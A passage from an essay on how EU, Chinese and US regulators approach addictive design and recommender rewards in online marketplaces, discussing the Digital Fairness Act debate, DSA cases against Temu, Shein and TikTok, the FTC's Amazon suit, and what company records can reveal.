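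### The objections to new rules

The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others also argued in the Commission's consultation that existing EU law already covers these harms. The argument is strongest for the largest platforms, which must already assess their risks. It is weaker for shops with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, because Articles 34, 35 and 38 of the DSA don't apply to them. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are too weak to prevent harm from manipulative and addictive design.

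Retailers' associations want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps, and to spare businesses that already comply from unnecessary burdens, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Costs matter, especially for small shops. The newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) reports that the Commission's impact assessment puts continuing compliance costs at €678 million a year, compared with benefits of €13.7 billion. But the benefits include the value of consumers' time, and the cost figure covers compliance spending, so it presumably leaves out lost sales.

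The think tank ITIF (2026) makes a more basic objection, that "addictive design" is a made-up category with no clinical evidence behind it. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and asks whether a definition based on "excessive" use would also cover books and television. People can lose time or money to a service without having a disorder, so the lack of a diagnosis doesn't settle the matter. But ITIF is right to question the definition. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, better content can lengthen sessions as much as more compulsive content does, so a regulator that looked only at time spent could penalise the better service.

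Critics on the other side think an off switch is too weak. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (roughly, "How the EU wants to protect consumers online"; Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Katarina Barley, a social democratic member of the European Parliament, who wants such features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears a new version of the cookie banner. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, replied that many adults like these features, such as streaks in exercise or language-learning apps. The KIDS Act would ban these features for children.

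Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, notes that the Commission considered making "off" the default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among people in the public consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be off unless users chose them. These respondents already favoured action, so they may not represent shoppers in general.

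For a shop, a default of "off" would probably protect more people, because an off switch helps only those who have noticed that they scroll too long. People who want a streak could still turn it on, so they would keep the benefits that Virkkunen describes.

### Temu, Shein and the Commission's reasoning about TikTok

The Commission opened a DSA case against the shopping platform Temu in October 2024. It suspected that Temu had failed in its duties to address illegal products and potentially addictive features, such as game-like rewards, to explain its recommender, and to offer recommendations not based on profiling. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products using general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission has since fined Temu €200 million.

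On 17 November 2026, the European Commission announced a further finding against Temu, again about illegal products (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). It described Temu's product checks and penalties as ineffective and its content moderation as weak. The finding is preliminary and does not concern the recommender or addictive design, and those parts of the case appear to remain open.

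The case against Shein, a fashion marketplace, is at an earlier stage. The Commission opened it in February 2026 over addictive design, the transparency of the recommender and illegal products. It does not appear to have made any findings on the first two.

A separate action under consumer law has got further. National authorities and the Commission notified Temu of many infringements in November 2024, and the authorities accepted the company's commitments on 26 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), Temu will stop pressuring shoppers with messages such as "almost sold out" and remove games, such as "spin the wheel", that people had to play before entering the shop. Genuine discounts will look different from mere comparisons with a reference price, and future versions of the site and app must follow the commitments.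 If Temu breaks them, national authorities can fine it.

This outcome partly supports the retailers, since existing law was enough to stop these practices. But stopping them took two years, and the published commitments mostly concern what shoppers see and are told. None of the main commitments requires Temu to change what its ranking policy is rewarded for.

The Commission's case on AliExpress, Alibaba's marketplace for buyers outside China, also covered ranking. AliExpress offered commitments that included clearer information about its recommender, and the Commission made them binding in June 2025. The commitments did not limit the recommender's objectives.

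The European Commission has said most about engagement signals in its investigation of the video app TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, it objects that the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. On this reasoning, interaction alone does not show that more of the same content is good for the user.

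The reasoning could extend to a shopping feed that shows more diet products to someone who keeps opening them, or more gambling accessories to someone trying to stop gambling. It applies less well to a feed that shows more kettles to someone who keeps opening pages about them. The Commission would have to show a serious risk to consumers or their well-being, not just repeated recommendations.

### China's ban and the American case against Amazon

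China's 2022 rules go further than EU law in regulating the algorithm itself. Article 8 bars companies from setting up algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive consumption. Companies must also regularly review their models, data and results. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations or use a version not based on their personal characteristics. Another article prohibits unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits.

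The rules apply to the kind of system Taobao and JD.com run, but they don't define excessive consumption. A return-visit bonus would be easier to defend for groceries than for a feed of novelty gadgets, but the rules set no threshold for either. The fines are tiny for companies of this size, although the authorities can also order changes and suspend updates to a service.

Some companies have to register their algorithms. In August 2022 the internet regulator published short descriptions of 30, including Taobao's, but these explained only in general terms how the systems worked and did not give any reward formulas. From November 2024 to February 2025, the regulator and three other agencies ran a campaign against problems including addictive recommendations and unfair personalised prices. They asked companies to check their own systems and correct faults. The campaign shows that the authorities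 take the rules seriously, but it does not show whether engineers changed the rewards for their ranking policies.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintains a monopoly. The FTC alleges that Amazon filled its search results with paid advertisements, including many it knew to be irrelevant, because the advertising revenue outweighed the lost sales. It says that Amazon staff called these advertisements "defects". It also alleges that Amazon favoured its own products in the results.

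Amazon denies breaking the law. Its general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the suit "wrong on the facts and the law" and said the practices it challenges have produced greater selection, lower prices and faster delivery. The judge set the trial for February 2027.

The alleged mechanism resembles the Bing bug, but Bing's engineers feared that users would leave. The FTC argues that Amazon can worsen its results because shoppers and sellers have too few alternatives. If so, return visits would be a poor safeguard at a dominant shop, because people would come back even when the results got worse.

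In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a separate FTC case over how people joined and left its Prime subscription. That case was about an interface, so the evidence was easier to find because anyone could go through the same screens. A regulator needs the company's records to prove that a ranking policy was trained to favour irrelevant advertisements.

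### What a regulator can learn from company records

Under the DSA, the Commission can obtain such records from the largest platforms. It can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it, inspect premises, and order access to databases and algorithms. These platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit and keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks.

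Regulators can start with the reward definition, which shows whether price counts as a gain, whether later visits earn a bonus and whether returns reduce the score. But the formula alone can mislead because, as with FeedRec's reward, the weight on a term is hard to interpret without knowing how large the quantity usually is. Regulators should therefore also ask for the average contribution of every term and a dated record of changes. They need the record because a company can change a term without renaming it, as Kuaishou did when it raised the "relevance" reward for newer merchants.

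A company's reward definition isn't enough to show whether its system harms users. Even when the definition looks harmless, a policy can exploit a faulty reward model, and engineers can select a version that changes users' tastes. A definition can also look worrying but have a harmless purpose. For example, a company might reward purchases over several months to avoid exaggerated listings that lose customers later.

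A regulator can use logs to check what the policy did to particular people, such as whether heavy spenders saw more expensive versions of the same product. But data protection law limits how long a company can keep personal data, and keeping every page shown to every shopper for years would be hard to justify. Keeping records for a random sample of shoppers, with names removed and access strictly limited, would probably be enough for most questions and would expose fewer people.

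Experiment records are the most valuable of the three because they can show what a change caused and what the company knew at launch. StubHub, for example, learned from its test how much more people spent when it hid its fees. Under a ban on drip pricing, a company with that result would find it hard to argue that hiding the fees made no difference.

A regulator should also look across many experiments. Suppose a shop ran 200 tests in a year and launched the 60 changes that raised sales most. The return rate rose in 42 of those 60 tests (70%), but in only 70 of the other 140 (50%). A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and it would suggest that choosing changes by sales favours ones that disappoint buyers. The regulator would still need to rule out innocent explanations. For example, the launched changes might have sold more clothes, which people return more often than kettles.

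A company can avoid damaging records by not measuring harm. If it never asks buyers whether they regret a purchase, its experiments will contain no evidence of regret. A regulator that punishes every bad result it finds in a company's files will encourage this. Regulators would do better to treat a missing measurement as a failure to assess risk, and to give some credit to a company that found a harm in a test and withdrew the change. For the largest platforms in the EU, Article 34 already provides a basis for treating missing measurements this way.
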